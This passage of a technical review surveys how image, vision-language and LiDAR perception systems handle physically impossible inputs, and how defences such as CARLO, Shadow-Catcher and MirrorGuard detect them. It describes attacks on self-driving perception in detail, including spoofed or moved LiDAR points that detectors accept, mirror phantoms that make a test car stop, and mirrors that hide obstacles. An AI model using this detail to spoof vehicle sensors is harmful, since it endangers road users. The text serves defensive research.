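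A school bus on its roof is rare but possible, and the plain background contains no ground for a bus to float above, so the experiment tests unusual inputs more than impossible ones. It still matters for tests with floating cars, because a tester who also tilts the car cannot tell whether the detector missed it because it was unsupported or because of its angle. Alcorn and colleagues added the difficult poses to the training images, but this did not help much with other objects of the same class.

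### Low confidence is a poor sign of implausibility

Perhaps a recognition model already signals that something is wrong, by being less confident about objects in odd places. Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, tested this idea against one of their own. They had one classifier label each object from its own pixels and a second label it with the help of the neighbouring objects. Their violation score is the disagreement between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

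$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to label $k$. The score is zero when they agree completely. For an elephant in a living room it is high, because the pixels indicate an elephant and the sofa makes one unlikely.

Acharya and colleagues reported results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-place object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. On the rendered apartments from *When Pigs Fly*, scoring objects by low confidence gave an AUC of 0.402, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Scoring them by disagreement gave 0.587, or 0.709 when the researchers supplied the correct object labels.

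Their own test set consisted of 106,036 photographs with an object pasted in. Disagreement scored 0.980 with correct boxes and labels, but 0.771 when a detector had to find the objects. Low confidence scored 0.043, which means the classifier was nearly always more confident about the pasted object than about the others. A reversal this strong suggests that the pasted objects differed from the rest in some way besides context. For example, about a third were two to five times their original size.

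A detector's confidence threshold therefore cannot also serve as a plausibility filter. Disagreement between classifiers works better, but it measures how unusual a scene is compared with the training data, so an elephant in a living room scores high although it is physically possible. This method also relies on labels and box positions, which hardly show whether an object touches the ground.

### Asking a model what is wrong

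Vision-language models can be asked directly about plausibility, though the wording affects the answer. *GlitchBench* (Taesiri, Feng and colleagues, 2023) contains 593 faulty video game frames, most showing objects that float or pass through solid surfaces. GPT-4V, the strongest model tested, identified the fault 57.2 percent of the time when asked what was unusual about the image, but 29.5 percent when asked what was wrong with it. It did better on obvious violations, such as a flying car, than on subtle ones, such as a badly bent arm.

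Even when *Breaking Common Sense* (2023) gave models an accurate written description of each odd picture, they explained the oddity only 68 percent of the time. *PhyDetEx* (2025) found that such models tend to assume that generated video is physically plausible. All of these tests mix many kinds of oddity, so they cannot show which physical relations a model checks.

Esfahani and colleagues built their benchmark to separate the relations. It has 500 scene families, each with one clean image and ten violated versions, for a total of 5,500 images. The scenes are simple rooms that contain spheres, boxes, cylinders and similar shapes. Rendering them all took about ten hours on one graphics processor. The researchers tried an early version of the task on the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, with these results:

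| Violation | What is wrong in the image | Share LLaVA labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Floating object | A gap separates the object from its support | 99.3% |
| Missing contact shadow | The dark line where object meets floor is gone | 98.0% |
| Missing cast shadow | The object casts no shadow | 100% |
| Wrong shadow direction | The shadow points the wrong way | 12.0% |
| Shadow and illumination disagree | The object is lit from one side, its shadow from another | 0% |
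| Missing reflection | A mirror omits an object in front of it | 39.3% |
| Reflection angle mismatch | The reflection does not fit the viewing angle | 80.0% |
| Wrong reflected object | The mirror shows a different object | 99.3% |
| Incorrect highlight | The bright spot on a surface is in the wrong place | 99.3% |
| Impossible occlusion | The farther object covers the nearer one | 0% |

Two pairs of labels overlap by design. A shadow that points the wrong way is also inconsistent with the lighting on its object, and Esfahani and colleagues consider floating and impossible occlusion closely related too. Their figures do not fit their explanation that LLaVA mistook impossible occlusion for floating. If LLaVA had labelled all 150 occlusion images "floating", about half of its floating labels would have been wrong, but the reported score for that label implies that almost none were.

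### The same violation made in a different way

For the main experiment, Esfahani and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 300 scene families and tested them on families they had not seen. The model had to choose among eleven labels, the ten violations and "clean". The headline measure is category macro-F1. For one label, let precision $P$ be the share of the model's uses of it that were correct, and recall $R$ the share of images with that label that the model found. Then

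$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{c=1}^{11} F_{1,c}$$

Macro-F1 counts every label equally, which matters here because only one image in eleven is clean. A program that labelled every image "violated" would be right 90.9 percent of the time. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA came close to doing this. It correctly labelled 97 percent of the violated images but only 2 percent of the clean ones.

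On new scenes of the same kind, the fine-tuned models scored 64.0 percent (LLaVA), 66.0 percent (InternVL3.5-8B) and 67.8 percent (Qwen2.5-VL-7B). Human raters scored 82.0 percent on a sample. The overlapping labels could account for much of the human shortfall. A rater who could only guess within the two overlapping pairs, but got everything else right, would have an F1 of 0.5 on those four labels and 1 on the other seven, which averages to 82 percent.

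Esfahani and colleagues then made the test harder in two ways. In the appearance shift, the shapes, materials and lighting were new, but the researchers made the violations by the same methods as in training. The intervention shift did the opposite. The rooms looked like the training rooms, but each violation came from a method the model had not seen. For example, a shadow can be made to point the wrong way by moving the light, or by transferring a shadow from a second render. The broken relation is the same either way, while the small traces left in the pixels differ. LLaVA's scores fell on both:

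| LLaVA after fine-tuning | New scenes | Appearance shift | Intervention shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the violation (category macro-F1) | 64.0% | 52.4% | 40.8% |
| Clean or violated (binary macro-F1) | 94.8% | 86.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct explanations | 77.4% | 68.3% | 58.9% |

LLaVA lost 23.2 points when the method of producing the wrong shadows changed, twice the 11.6 points it lost to new shapes and lighting. These losses are much larger than the statistical uncertainty, which was at most 2.6 points either way. A change of method should not affect a model that has learned how shadows relate to light. Esfahani and colleagues conclude that LLaVA had relied partly on cues from how the images were made, such as a faint boundary around a transferred shadow.

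Their reading is probably right, though the evidence has gaps. They matched the size and strength of the violations across methods but tested people only on the standard scenes, so the new violations may simply have been harder to see. They also report the two shifts only for LLaVA, the weakest of the three models on standard scenes. Even under the intervention shift, LLaVA kept a good part of its ability, separating clean from violated images far better than chance.

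The previous section described how MonoDepth used shadows as a shortcut, detecting a fridge only after van Dijk and de Croon added a dark shadow beneath it. The benchmark shows that a shadow can also mislead a diagnostic test, if a model learns to detect the edit and ignores the lighting.

### A chair that turns the wrong way

Two views of a scene can also be checked against each other. When a camera moves through an otherwise still room, each object's appearance has to change in a way that fits the camera's path. Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) broke this rule in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, using three rendered views of the same room. They erased an object from the second view, filled the hole, and pasted in the same object as it looked in the third view. A chair might then appear turned or tilted in a way that does not match the rest of the room.

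Models and people saw the first view, with its objects marked by letters, next to the edited second view, and had to name the inconsistent object. Over 615 pairs, people were right 84.8 percent of the time. The best model, GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, scored 34.2 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for guessing. GPT-5 did no better with more reasoning, scoring 30.2 percent on the high setting. The models date from 2025, so later ones may do better.

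Khangaonkar and colleagues tested whether editing traces alone were enough to identify the answer. In one control, they pasted the object back unchanged, which left the traces but no inconsistency. In another, they left the second view untouched.

| Share choosing the target object | Inconsistent | Pasted back unchanged | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (low reasoning) | 34.2% | 15.1% | 13.7% |
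| Gemini 2.5 Pro (medium reasoning) | 29.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.6% | 21.3% | 22.0% |

The two control columns are nearly equal, so the editing traces made little difference. When the researchers filled in a much larger area around each object, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 48.0 percent, which shows that models use such traces when they are large enough.

The controls also show that overall accuracy makes Qwen and GPT-5 look much closer than they are. When nothing was wrong with the target, Qwen still chose it 22 percent of the time, perhaps because the target tended to be a prominent object. The inconsistency raised Qwen's rate by only 5.6 points, compared with 20.5 for GPT-5.

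Some pairs show a change that is physically possible. Khangaonkar and colleagues classed a pasted object as plausible if it was tilted by less than five degrees. Someone could have turned a pasted chair, for example, by that much between the two pictures, so the pair counts as inconsistent only because the task assumes that nothing moved. People found 80.1 percent of the plausible objects and 86.3 percent of the more tilted ones, while GPT-5 found 30.4 and 35.3 percent.

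### From rooms to roads

The experiments mostly used apartments, plain rooms with geometric shapes, and video games rather than road scenes, and Alcorn and colleagues' vehicles had no road beneath them. Several of the tested systems answer questions in words, whereas a driving system's detector outputs boxes and confidence values. So the percentages don't estimate how often a car would accept a floating vehicle.

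The methods carry over better. A team that trains a plausibility check on rendered street scenes can leave one way of making each violation out of training, as Esfahani and colleagues did, and then test the check on it. The team should also score recognition and diagnosis separately.

The two-view test needs more adaptation because road users move. A cyclist can turn between two frames, so a change between successive frames is a violation only if the cyclist could not have made it in that time. Two cameras on the same vehicle avoid this problem by recording the cyclist at the same instant.

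The support rule can become a road check with the help of the shadow. If the sun stands at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, a point $b$ metres above a flat road casts its shadow at a distance

$$s = \frac{b}{\tan\theta}$$

from the spot directly below it. The first section described an edited image that fitted two interpretations equally well: an ordinary car floating 0.75 metres up, or a three-metre-tall car standing on the road twice as far away. With the sun at 45 degrees, the shadow of the floating car's tyres would fall 0.75 metres to the side of the point beneath them, while the standing car's shadow would touch its tyres. A program could therefore compute $b = s\tan\theta$ from the image and use it as a violation score for support.

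None of these experiments tested such a check on a road. The rooms in Esfahani and colleagues' benchmark always contain a lamp that casts shadows, so a missing shadow there is always an error. Under a cloudy sky, a parked car may cast no clear shadow, and a check trained in those rooms could wrongly flag the scene as impossible.

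## LiDAR point clouds that break the rules of occlusion

A LiDAR sensor supplies its own light and measures only the nearest surface along each beam, so a parked car leaves an empty region, or shadow, behind it in the point cloud regardless of sunlight. Each point therefore indicates that something solid reflected the beam there and that nothing solid stood between that spot and the sensor.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether car detectors use the rules of occlusion. They moved the laser points of distant or half-hidden cars to directly in front of the vehicle, where a real car would return far more points. Three detectors of different designs still reported cars.

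### How many points a car should return

A LiDAR sends out its beams at fixed angles, so they spread apart with distance. If neighbouring beams are $\Delta\theta$ apart horizontally and $\Delta\varphi$ vertically, in radians, a surface of area $A$ that faces the sensor at distance $r$ intercepts about

$$N \approx \frac{A}{r^2\,\Delta\theta\,\Delta\varphi}$$

beams. At twice the distance, the same car returns a quarter of the points. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, counted the points inside the labelled boxes of the KITTI street recordings:

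| Distance from the LiDAR | Average points per car | Average points per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 |
| 45–50 m | 36 | 16 |

The formula fits these averages well. The middle of the 20–25 m band is three times as far away as the middle of the 5–10 m band, so a car there should return a ninth of 2,040 points, or 227. The measured average is 208.

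A car returns few LiDAR points when it is far away or when a van in front of it intercepts most of the beams. In both cases, the rest of the point cloud accounts for the low count. Neither explanation applies to an unobstructed car 5 to 8 metres ahead, which Sun and colleagues estimate returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees of the sensor's view.

A low point count is weak evidence on its own that a car is fake. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) notes that a LiDAR registers nothing when a surface absorbs the pulse, so a nearby black car might also return few points. But beams that pass through a fake car return from the road and houses behind it, so a good check looks for those returns instead of only counting points on the car.

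### Moving the points of real cars

The three detectors organise the points differently. The detector in Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software, flattens them into a grid seen from above. PointPillars sorts them into vertical columns, and PointRCNN processes the points directly.

For one edit, Sun and colleagues picked 100 KITTI scenes that each contained an occluded car. They moved that car's points to 5 to 8 metres ahead of the sensor, with no other object in between, so the car's shape was still incomplete but nothing hid the missing part. For the other edit, they did the same with 100 cars more than 30 metres away. These cars kept the wide spacing between their points, so a car moved from 30 metres to 6 had only a twenty-fifth of the points it should have.

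Both edits are sensitivity tests, since the detector should reject the moved car or at least become much less confident about it. All three detectors found every moved car. Confidence changed by less than 10 percent for 99.5 percent of the occluded cars, and by less than 7.5 percent for 99.5 percent of the distant cars. All three detectors also identified one set of only 38 points, less than 5 degrees wide, as a car 6 metres ahead.

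The researchers then ran a larger test on nearly 15,000 KITTI point clouds. They prepared 200 sets of up to 200 points, half taken from real occluded cars and half computed from a 3D model of a car, and placed them 5 to 8 metres ahead. The average acceptance rate, which the paper calls the attack success rate, was about 80 percent, and all three detectors exceeded 80 percent when a fake had more than 60 points. Nearly all of these fakes existed only in edited recordings. The rates do not measure how often a car on the road would encounter such points.

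### Why the detectors accept them

A detector has to draw a full-sized box around a car even if only its rear corner is visible, and its training data include many such cars labelled with complete boxes. In principle, the detector could learn that a partly visible car must have something in front of it. Sun and colleagues argue that convolution makes this hard, because each filter combines values from a small neighbourhood. A van 8 metres away and the car it partly hides at 20 metres are 12 metres apart in a top-down grid, so the network tends to estimate the box from the car's own points.

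Training does little to stop a detector from ignoring the van. Recordings of real streets contain no sparse, incomplete cars standing in the open a few metres ahead, so ignoring the van causes no extra mistakes on those recordings.

The distant cars pass because designers leave location out of many of a detector's features, so that it can recognise a car wherever it stands. Apollo 5.0 has no location information in its input grid, and PointRCNN measures each candidate's points from the centre of its box. This helps with ordinary cars, but without the distance a network cannot tell whether 70 points are too few.

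Sun and colleagues also tested PointPillars and PointRCNN at intermediate stages of training. As the detectors got better at finding real cars, they also detected more of the fake ones. That fits the explanation, since a detector that gets better at completing partial cars will complete the fake ones too.

To teach the detectors to reject fakes, the researchers added two 60-point fakes to every training scene, in places where nothing would have hidden a real car, and retrained both detectors. The rate at which PointPillars accepted fakes fell only from 83.6 to 70.1 percent, and PointRCNN's fell from 88.3 to 79.7 percent. Both detectors' scores on KITTI's "hard" cars, which are the most heavily occluded, dropped by more than 10 percent. Because the fakes had the same local shape as real occluded cars, a network that cannot connect a car with the object hiding it can reject the fakes only by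 becoming worse at finding the real ones. This would be a bad trade-off on a road, where a half-hidden car may be about to pull out.

### Checking whether the beams got through

A separate program can instead check each detected box for violations of the occlusion rules. Sun and colleagues built one called CARLO, which computes two violation scores from the beams that point toward the box.

The free-space ratio $f$ measures how much of the box is empty. CARLO divides the space into cubes 25 centimetres wide and marks them all as occupied. It then follows each beam from the sensor to the point where it stopped and marks every cube on the way as free:

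$$f = \frac{\text{free cubes in the box}}{\text{all cubes in the box}}$$

A hypothetical box 4 metres long, 1.75 metres wide and 1.5 metres high holds $16 \times 7 \times 6 = 672$ cubes. If the car is real, the beams cross some air above the bonnet and then stop at the bodywork. If they mark 84 cubes as free, $f = 84/672 = 0.125$. If the car is a fake made of 60 points, most beams go straight through and mark perhaps 588 cubes as free, which gives $f = 0.875$. A beam that never returns marks no cubes as free, so a black car that absorbs the light still counts as solid by this definition.

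The ranges of $f$ for KITTI's real cars and for 600 computed fakes did not overlap, even after the researchers allowed for inaccurate boxes. But following every beam took about 100 milliseconds per car, the same time a LiDAR scanning ten times a second takes to complete one turn.

The laser-penetration ratio $g$ is quicker because it uses only the end points of the beams:

$$g = \frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{front}} + N_{\text{inside}} + N_{\text{behind}}}$$

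The three counts are the points in front of the box, inside it and behind it, within the cone of beams aimed at it. Suppose 2,000 beams return from that cone. With a real car, 20 might stop at a signpost in front, 1,900 at the car and 80 behind it, so $g = 0.04$. With the 60-point fake, 20 still stop at the signpost, but 1,680 return from behind the box. The other 300 end inside it, 60 at the fake's points and 240 on the road surface at the bottom of the box. This gives $g = 0.84$.

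The weakness of $g$ is that those 240 road points make an empty box look more solid than it is. A detector that draws the box too wide causes the opposite error, because beams that pass beside a real car then count as passing through it. With realistic box errors, the ranges of $g$ for real and fake cars overlapped.

CARLO therefore computes $g$ for every box and $f$ only for the doubtful ones. If real cars had values of $g$ up to 0.5 and fakes had values down to 0.4, CARLO would keep a box clearly below 0.4, reject one clearly above 0.5 and compute $f$ for anything in between. Computing $g$ took about 5 milliseconds, and the whole check averaged 8.5 milliseconds per car. If the times simply add up, only about 3.5 percent of boxes needed the slower computation of $f$.

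With the largest fakes, CARLO cut the acceptance rate from over 95 percent to under 9.5 percent. The average over all sizes fell from about 80 percent to about 5.5 percent. The fakes that still got through mostly had badly placed bounding boxes, which shifted both ratios toward those of real cars. CARLO also rejected some ordinary errors, such as a flower bed that a detector had mistaken for a car, which slightly raised the detection score on unedited scenes.

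At least 99.5 percent of the boxes that CARLO rejected were fakes. Its precision would be lower in normal traffic, where there are almost no fakes, because every test scene contained one. The published figures imply that CARLO wrongly rejected at most about one car per 200 scenes, which could still mean one every 20 seconds at ten scans a second. All the wrongly rejected cars were at least 40 metres away, so these errors would seldom affect immediate braking.

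No software check can detect every fake. Sun and colleagues estimate that a fake car with around 1,500 well-placed points would be indistinguishable from a real one at this level, and they recommend that the vehicle brake for it.

### Giving the network the sensor's own view

The same team also tried to make the detector itself sensitive to occlusion. They used the front view, an image in which each pixel stands for one beam direction. A point at $(x, y, z)$, measured from the sensor, goes to the column and row

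$$c = \left\lfloor \frac{\arctan(y/x)}{\Delta\theta} \right\rfloor, \qquad r = \left\lfloor \frac{\arctan\!\left(z/\sqrt{x^2+y^2}\right)}{\Delta\varphi} \right\rfloor$$

The van and the car it hides are 12 metres apart on the ground but adjacent in this image, so a convolutional filter can cover both. A fake object with few points also looks odd in the front view, because its points are scattered among background pixels.

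Adding the front view as an extra input did not help detectors reject fakes. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two earlier designs that use this input, MV3D and MVF, on top of PointPillars, and both accepted as many fakes as PointPillars alone. When the researchers set the front-view features to zero, the networks detected real cars almost as well as before, which shows that they had relied mainly on the top-down or 3D features.

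In their own design, sequential view fusion, a first network uses only the front view to estimate each point's probability of belonging to a vehicle. The detector then receives the 3D points with these probabilities attached. Here, removing the front-view information did hurt detection.

| PointPillars version | Average acceptance of fakes | Detection score, moderate cars | Detection score, hard cars |
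|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 80% | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| With CARLO | about 5.5% | 78.6 | 73.6 |
| With sequential view fusion | about 2.3% | 74.1 | 70.2 |

The acceptance rates are averages over all the detectors tested with each method, and the detection scores are average precision on unedited KITTI scenes. Sequential view fusion accepted fewer than half as many fakes as CARLO, but it required retraining and scored about two to three points lower on real cars. CARLO looks like the better choice for a vehicle already on the road. The view-fusion result is more useful for diagnosis because it shows that a network can learn to reject these fakes when its input places the hidden object next to whatever hides it.

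### Laser shadows

CARLO works for cars, but pedestrians are too small for it, because a box around a person holds only a few dozen of its cubes. When Hau and colleagues thinned real pedestrians to 60 points and placed them 6 metres ahead, $f$ was zero for most of these fakes, as it was for pedestrians with all their points. The values of $g$ for real and fake pedestrians overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8.

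*Shadow-Catcher* looks at the ground behind the object instead. In 120 KITTI scenes, the researchers could identify a laser shadow, an empty region behind the object, for 597 of 607 labelled objects. The length of the shadow follows from similar triangles. If the sensor is $H$ metres above the road and an object of height $h$ ends $d$ metres away, the shadow extends a further

$$l = \frac{d\,h}{H-h}$$

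If the sensor is 2 metres above the ground and the far end of a 1.5-metre-tall car is 10 metres away, the car's shadow is 30 metres long. An object taller than the sensor casts an infinitely long shadow, so the program sets a maximum length.

Real laser shadows contain a few stray points, mostly near the edges, so a check that required them to be completely empty would reject many real objects. *Shadow-Catcher* gives each point a weight according to its position. Let $s$ run from 0 at the object to 1 at the far end of the shadow, and $m$ from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side. The weight is

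$$w = 0.5^{(s+m)/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls. The anomaly score is the average weight, rescaled so that a point right behind the object scores 1 and a point in a far corner scores 0. With $\alpha = 1$, chosen here for easy arithmetic, a stray point at $s = m = 0.9$ scores about 0.05. Points spread evenly over the whole region, as when beams pass through a fake, score about 0.36. The researchers set the threshold at 0.2 and counted only points within 20 centimetres of the ground, to leave out branches and signs.

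An average has a weakness, because a single stray point right behind a real pedestrian scores 1. The program therefore re-examines suspicious shadows, counting the clusters of points and measuring their density. Ghost objects usually have several dense clusters behind them, while most real objects have none.

Hau and colleagues tested the method on 600 scenes with an added car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 metres ahead. The anomaly score flagged 94 percent of the fakes, but also 6.9 percent of real objects, often because a larger object stood behind them. The second step separated ghosts from real objects with about 96 percent accuracy. The researchers report that their method is more than twice as fast as CARLO, but they compare it only with CARLO's free-space step, which takes 100 milliseconds. Their method averaged about 20 milliseconds for a fake car, while the complete CARLO check took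 8.5 milliseconds on different hardware.

The method also has a short range. A real pedestrian 10 to 15 metres away returns about 200 points, the most a fake could have in the test. At that distance a fake could match both the pedestrian and the shadow, so the researchers put the reliable range at 10 metres. A LiDAR with more beams would extend it, because a fake would need more points to look solid.

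Shadows can also reveal objects that a detector has missed. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022), a program searches for empty ground in an area 10 metres wide and 30 metres long ahead of the vehicle. It traces the beams from each empty patch back toward the sensor and groups the points along the way. If none of the detector's boxes contains these points, the program reports an unidentified obstacle. Across 7,480 KITTI scenes, it matched shadows to 10,259 of 10,426 labelled objects, or 98.4 percent. Most of the objects it missed were at the edge of the search area, so their shadows fell outside it.

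To imitate a hidden object, the researchers deleted its label from the detector's output. The 98.4 percent therefore describes how reliably ordinary objects cast recognisable shadows, and an object that someone had disguised might behave differently. The program also had a false-positive rate of 11.9 percent, though many of the false positives were real objects without a label, such as road dividers and traffic lights. It misplaced the near edge of an obstacle by 1.8 metres on average. This version took 36.5 seconds per scene, so it could help to review recordings but was too slow to run in a moving car.

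### Real returns in the wrong place

LiDAR hardware has changed since 2020. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses and mark them with a kind of fingerprint, which makes it impractical to add artificial points to a live scan. Artificial points like those in Sun and colleagues' test are therefore less of a threat to vehicles with these sensors. But moving the cars tested the detectors rather than the sensor, and a better sensor does not make a detector account for occlusion. PointPillars is still one of the detectors in Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system.

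A mirror can produce a phantom object from real LiDAR returns. The beam reflects off the mirror to another object and returns by the same route, but the sensor calculates the object's position as if the path were straight. If the mirror is 5 metres away and the object is 3 metres from the mirror, the sensor places the object 8 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be only road. The resulting point cloud appears to show an object behind the mirror, which is physically impossible because an opaque mirror would hide anything behind it.

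In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) recorded such phantoms with a test car running Autoware. The detector CenterPoint reported a car with 65 percent confidence when the mirror measured 0.36 square metres, and with 74 percent confidence when it measured 0.6 square metres. A smaller mirror produced only an "unknown" object. In autonomous mode at 8 km/h, the test car stopped for the phantom.

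Mirrors can also hide objects. When a mirror stood in front of a traffic cone 4 metres ahead, the cone vanished from the point cloud and Autoware marked the space as free. The mirror reflected the beams onto the ground, so their returns looked like open road. A program that searches for empty patches could miss the hidden cone because these returns fill the patch with plausible points.

Checks from 2020 do not catch the phantoms either. Bouferroum and colleagues tried CARLO on 191 of them, and it missed every one. ADoPT, which checks whether points move consistently from scan to scan, also missed them all, and *Shadow-Catcher* could not separate the phantoms from real cars. This is probably because a phantom has a dense front and an empty shadow, as a real car does. The beams stop at a solid surface, though not where the LiDAR places it, and none returns from farther away in the same direction.

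*MirrorGuard* applies the occlusion rule to the mirror instead of the phantom. It searches each scan for large, flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors, then looks for points that seem to lie behind one. For a point $p$, measured from the sensor, and a mirror through $m_0$ with perpendicular direction $\hat n$, it computes

$$\lambda = \frac{m_0 \cdot \hat n}{p \cdot \hat n}$$

The beam crosses the mirror's plane at a fraction $\lambda$ of the distance from the sensor to the point. In the example above, $\lambda = 5/8$. If $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and the crossing lies within the mirror's edges, the beam cannot have reached the point directly and must have been reflected.

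The program also checks brightness. The laser light that produces a phantom bounces off the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects 80 percent of the light passes on only 64 percent. The recorded phantoms were only 14 to 17 percent as bright as other surfaces at the same range, so the reflected object and the angle must also have dimmed them. *MirrorGuard* waits for several scans to confirm the phantom before it deletes the points.

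On nine recordings with a real mirror, it removed 96.3 percent of the phantom's points, and 98.3 percent of the points it removed belonged to reflections. It deleted only 483 of the 22.9 million other points. Bouferroum and colleagues then switched off parts of the program to see what each contributed:

| Version | Phantom points removed | Share of removed points that were reflections |
|---|---|---|
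| Complete | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| Without the opacity test | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Without the brightness tests | 89.2% | 97.8% |

The opacity test mainly keeps real objects from being mistaken for phantoms, while the brightness tests help find more of the phantom. Neither is sufficient alone, and a version that only checked whether a beam crossed the mirror's outline had a precision of 58.4 percent. Real scans blur the mirror's edges, and the first search also picks up many flat surfaces that are not mirrors.

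Trained networks did well only on mirrors like those they had seen. LMNet found 98.4 percent of the phantom points when its training recordings included the same mirror angle, but 50 percent when the angle was outside its training range. The fine-tuned LLaVA model in the previous section had a similar problem with shadows altered in an unfamiliar way. The equation for $\lambda$ holds at any angle, which is a good reason to write this constraint into the program instead of relying on a network to learn it.

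*MirrorGuard* deletes points before they reach any detector, whereas CARLO removes only the box. This matters because Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in the vehicle's path, including a cluster of points without a label. In simulated drives, the vehicle stopped in all 20 runs with a mirror phantom and in none of the 20 with *MirrorGuard*. In five further runs with another car following, each unnecessary stop led to a rear-end collision, and *MirrorGuard* prevented all five.

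The protection delays points near a suspected mirror, which reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after their scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. A real pedestrian in that part of the scan would appear equally late, and at 20 km/h the vehicle covers 4.1 metres in 0.73 seconds. On average, the program held back about 5 percent of a scan. The real recordings also come from one site and one LiDAR, with flat mirrors that did not move. Glass facades and wet roads produce reflections every day, but Bouferroum and colleagues list a dedicated test of them as future work. They suggest that a LiDAR recording several returns per pulse might detect the mirror and the phantom in a single measurement, which would make the opacity test more direct.

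### When the camera disagrees

When the LiDAR detects a phantom, a camera shows an empty road in the same place, which violates the agreement constraint between the two sensors. Discarding any object that violates this constraint may seem simpler, but Yahia and colleagues warn that this rule would also discard real obstacles. At night, a camera can miss a pedestrian whom the LiDAR measures clearly, and the disagreement looks the same as with a phantom.

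They also pointed a thermal camera at the phantom's location and found that it was the same temperature as the surrounding ground. This check works if real objects are warmer or cooler than the road. That difference can disappear on a hot day, and it may be small for a car parked overnight. Rain or dirt on the lens makes the check even less reliable. Comparing sensors also does not help a driving model that makes no use of its LiDAR data.

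If a vehicle brakes at a 9 percent chance of a collision, as in the first section's example, a camera check would have to be cautious about ruling out objects. Suppose that on a dark road, 20 of every 100 objects that only the LiDAR reports are real and would be hit without braking. The vehicle should brake for all 100, although 80 of the stops would be unnecessary. Ignoring such an object would be justified only if the camera worked well enough in those conditions to bring the chance of a collision below 9 percent.

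## Objects pasted into road images and the consistency of detections

The tests described so far score the perception system on the object that breaks the physical rule. Metamorphic testing can instead score it on everything around that object. If a tester pastes a van into a street photograph without covering anything, a detector that found a cyclist across the road in the original photograph should find the cyclist again.

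*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) presents MetaOD, a tool based on this idea. MetaOD needs only a detector's inputs and outputs, so Wang and Su could also test commercial services whose inner workings are secret.

### The relation

Let $D(x)$ be the detector's output for a photograph $x$. It is a set of triples $(b_k, l_k, c_k)$, each with a box, a label and a confidence value. Pasting an object $o$ into $x$ gives the edited image $x'$. The metamorphic relation is

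$$\mathcal{E}\Big(D(x),\; D(x') \setminus \{(b_o, l_o, c_o)\}\Big) = \text{true}$$

Wang and Su deliberately left the detection of the pasted object out of the second term, because a detector may miss an object that blends badly with its background, and they did not want to count that as an error.

The criterion $\mathcal{E}$ decides whether the two sets are equal, with some tolerance because boxes often drift by a few pixels. MetaOD treats the original boxes as correct and computes the average precision of the new ones. A new box matches an old one if their labels agree and their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is above a threshold such as 0.5. The relation holds if average precision, averaged over all classes, is 100 percent.

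Suppose a detector finds two cars and a cyclist, and a tester pastes a third car between them:

| Object | Box before | Box after | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near car | 100 × 60 pixels | Same size, 5 pixels to the right | 0.90 | Kept |
| Cyclist | 30 × 80 pixels | Top 35 pixels only | 0.44 | Lost |
| Distant car | 60 × 40 pixels | None | 0 | Lost |
| Pasted car | None | Found | – | Ignored |

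The detector kept one of two cars, so average precision is 50 percent for cars. Average precision is zero for cyclists because the new box is too small to match. The mean is 25 percent and the relation fails.

The distant car cannot be both present and absent, so one of the detector's two outputs is wrong, but the test does not show which. If the "distant car" was really a rubbish skip, losing the box was an improvement. If the detector misses a pedestrian in both images, there is no violation. Small changes can also look large, because with a confidence threshold of 0.5, a box disappears when its confidence falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

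### Choosing the object and its place

Wang and Su collected objects by running a segmentation network on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a general-purpose image collection. The network cut out 5,843 objects in 79 classes. MetaOD discards the smallest 90 percent, many of which are blurred or incomplete. For each class in the background photograph, it picks the cut-out that looks most like the objects already there and resizes it to their average size.

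MetaOD then places the cut-out close to an existing object, without overlap. In a pilot with 50 photographs and a pasted bird, this caused errors in 17.0 percent of images, compared with 9.8 percent for random positions. Wang and Su think a nearby object disturbs the image regions that the detector uses to recognise the existing one. When a position causes an error, MetaOD moves the cut-out in steps toward the centre of all the objects, to find more varied images that still cause errors.

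None of these steps ensures that a pasted car is on the road. The average size also does not account for distance, so a pasted car is equally large at the near and far ends of a street. MetaOD can therefore violate the support and size constraints by accident.

Wang and Su measured how natural the edited images looked by comparing their edge directions with those of the originals, and found an overlap of 98 to 99 percent. But most of each image is unchanged, so an image with a small car pasted into the sky would probably score about as well as one with the car on the road.

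### Errors and retraining

Wang and Su tested eight detectors on 500 background photographs. Four were online services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four were public models. Of 292,206 edited images, 38,345 (13.1 percent) caused an error, and the rates for individual detectors ranged from 10.5 to 15.6 percent. They checked about 800 of these images by hand and found only missed objects and detections of objects that were not there, with no wrong labels or badly sized boxes.

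These rates do not measure how often a detector would fail in traffic, because most of the photographs show everyday scenes and the tool searches for positions that cause errors. About a quarter of the faulty images came from moving an object that had already caused an error.

For the retraining experiment, Wang and Su switched to road photographs. They trained a small detector on 900 of them, then continued the training in three ways and tested the results on 100 other photographs:

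| Images in the continued training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
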